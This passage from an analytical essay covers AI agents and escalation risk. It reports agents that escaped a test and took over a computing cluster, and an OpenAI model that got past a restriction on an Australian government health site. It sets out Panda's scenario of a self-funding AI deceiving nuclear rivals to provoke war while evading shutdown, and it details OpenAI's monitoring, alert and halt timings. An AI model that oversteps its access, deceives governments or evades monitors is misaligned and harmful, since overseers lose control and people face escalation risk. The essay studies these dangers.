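The experiment used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and let them only give in or refuse. Some needed special instructions to respond sensibly even to ordinary threats. The experiment also had no Alice, so it did not test whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat. She would have to believe that Bob's agent cared equally about both threats, and then she would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats,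 but this might leave him worse off if Alice had never heard of the surrogate goal.

### Agents that left their tests

The plans described so far assume that software does what its owner has committed it to do. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, did not, and they ended up taking over the computing cluster that was running their test. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the episode in a series of lectures, speaking for himself. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, but that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

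American politicians treated the breach as a reason to control AI companies. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic led to calls for a law requiring an emergency "kill switch" and to a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development.

Another OpenAI model had already entered a foreign government's computers in June, during an internal test. It was looking for statistics on Australian spending on medicines when it came up against a restriction on a government health website. According to TechCentral.ie's *Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal*, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, said it "effectively climbed over the fence". The model reached files that were not public. OpenAI found the breach in August and told Australia on 10 September, through a general email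 address that staff check once a day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. Anews' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) reports that he called it unacceptable and said that three other government systems might also have been affected. It also reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern", including about how the company had notified Australia. He called the breach a reason to set standards for AI. Australia's national cybersecurity agency was involved in the investigation, and the government had no evidence that personal information had been taken. OpenAI apologised, and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that it agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee.

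Albanese treated the breach as a company's failure rather than a hostile act by the United States. That was easier because Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. In Payne's games, by contrast, opponents took undisclosed accidents for deliberate moves. If a Chinese company's model had entered an American health agency's servers, and American officials had found it before anyone in China reported it, they would have had little reason to assume an accident after Volt Typhoon.

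News of the breach broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) argues that the breach raised the prospect, for the first time, of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Accidental escalation is an old idea, but people mostly associated it with stray aircraft and confused officers. An AI agent can commit such a hostile act by doing its job well enough to get through a security barrier.

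### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives CNN's account. An analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report and sent it out.

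Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report again. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that they worked out where the claim had come from and stopped the operation before anything happened at sea. The ship continued on its way, so China had no boarding to retaliate for. Neither the Pentagon nor the command commented officially on the incident, according to Hindustan Times. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the American government had no single standard for checking what its AI tools produce.

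One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war", a phrase that The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* repeats. This goes further than the known facts, since China might have answered a boarding with a protest and the account depends on anonymous sources. But boarding a rival's ship by force is a serious step, and the United States came close to taking it without intending a confrontation with China. Biddle argues that the episode deserved more attention than the breaches at AI laboratories, because it involved two nuclear powers and a danger that already exists.

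The chatbot did not escape or act by itself. The Americans kept control of their forces throughout but nearly used them because of a false belief. Game theory usually treats mistaken beliefs as incomplete information. In this case, the only remedy was that someone checked the evidence in time.

### A war started by a third party

Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, asks what would happen if an AI system deliberately created such a false belief. A catalytic war is a war between two nuclear states that a third party deliberately provokes. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear state, an ally hoping to pull in its protector, or a terrorist group. Panda adds an AI system that can pay for its own computing and keep running without human help, which would make it harder to shut down than one that runs only on a developer's machines.

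The system could provoke a crisis between nuclear powers even if it did not want a nuclear war. Suppose it wants more computing power, and two nuclear rivals, A and B, start to regulate the data centres it relies on. A crisis between them might distract both governments. To cause one, the system could attack A's networks and leave evidence that pointed to B, send false messages between them, or pay a militia to start trouble on a disputed border. Panda also imagines it posing for years as an independent analyst of B's missiles and building a perfect record. Then, during a crisis, it would publish false evidence that B had moved its warheads.

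Even if A detected the AI system, A might believe that B controlled it. Suppose A finds an intruder in its military networks. Putting its forces on higher alert would do A 25 units of harm but prevent an attack by B that would do 100. A careful government would raise the alert if it thought the chance that B was behind the intrusion was above 25 percent. A might therefore escalate even if it thought there was a 70 percent chance that an independent AI system was responsible and only a 30 percent chance that B was. B would then see A's forces preparing for war and have to guess why.

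Panda presents this as a plausible near-term problem and invites readers to debate each scenario. It would require an AI system to support itself in secret, see an advantage in a crisis and remain convincing while intelligence agencies looked for it. In the case of the Chinese ship, a single false report put aircraft in the air, which suggests that one step in the argument is realistic. The case also suggests that governments can catch such an error before acting on it. But those officials were dealing with a mistake, and an AI system trying to deceive them would probably have left more convincing evidence.

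Panda distinguishes this danger from that of a faulty automatic launch system. This danger can arise even if the AI system has no access to nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not remove it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning training for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

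OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

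Part of the system examines what the model writes as it reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this text doesn't always reveal a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist told Fortune that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their motives.

Rivals did not copy the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one. That claim looks too confident, since TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic also found that its models had broken into three organisations during limited tests.

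OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

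### Whether a side must be able to stop its own agents

Most of the delay comes before anyone gives the halt order. An alert may take 30 minutes and the review another 30, so an agent might have an hour to act before the 35 seconds begin. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach.

Suppose staff notice a dangerous agent 90 percent of the time, decide to stop it in time in 80 percent of those cases, and have a halt system that works 99 percent of the time. They would stop about 71 percent of dangerous agents in time. A perfect halt system would raise this to 72 percent, while noticing 99 percent of dangerous agents would raise it to 78 percent. A halt system also can't recall files the agent has copied or a false report it has sent, or stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

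A side that can't stop its own agents doesn't have escalation control, however strong it is. Its threats are also less effective. Suppose a company's agents are damaging a rival's network, which will cost the rival 40 if it continues. The company offers to call the agents off in return for a concession that would cost the rival 10. Let *s* be the chance that the company can stop them. The rival's expected cost is 10 + 40(1 − *s*) if it concedes and 40 if it refuses, so it should concede only if *s* is above 25 percent. If the concession cost 30, *s* would have to be above 75 percent.

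Automated threats also depend on the ability to hold back. The owner gives up only the choice of whether to respond after a rival crosses a line. The system must still do nothing if the rival does not cross it, which is why false alarms weaken the threat. An agent that breaks into networks whatever the rival does gives the rival no reason to hold back. An owner who automates a threat therefore needs better control over the software than one who keeps the final decision. When OpenAI's models left their test environments, no one had intended a threat.

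To control a dispute, an actor must be able to stop and must also convince its rival that the harm was an accident. A government whose hackers had been caught could blame a runaway agent, and the excuse would become more plausible as real accidents became more common. An owner can make an honest explanation easier to believe by reporting quickly and handing over records that the victim can check. OpenAI gave Australia technical information for its investigation only after a delay of weeks. In a crisis between nuclear rivals, the victim might have acted long before then.
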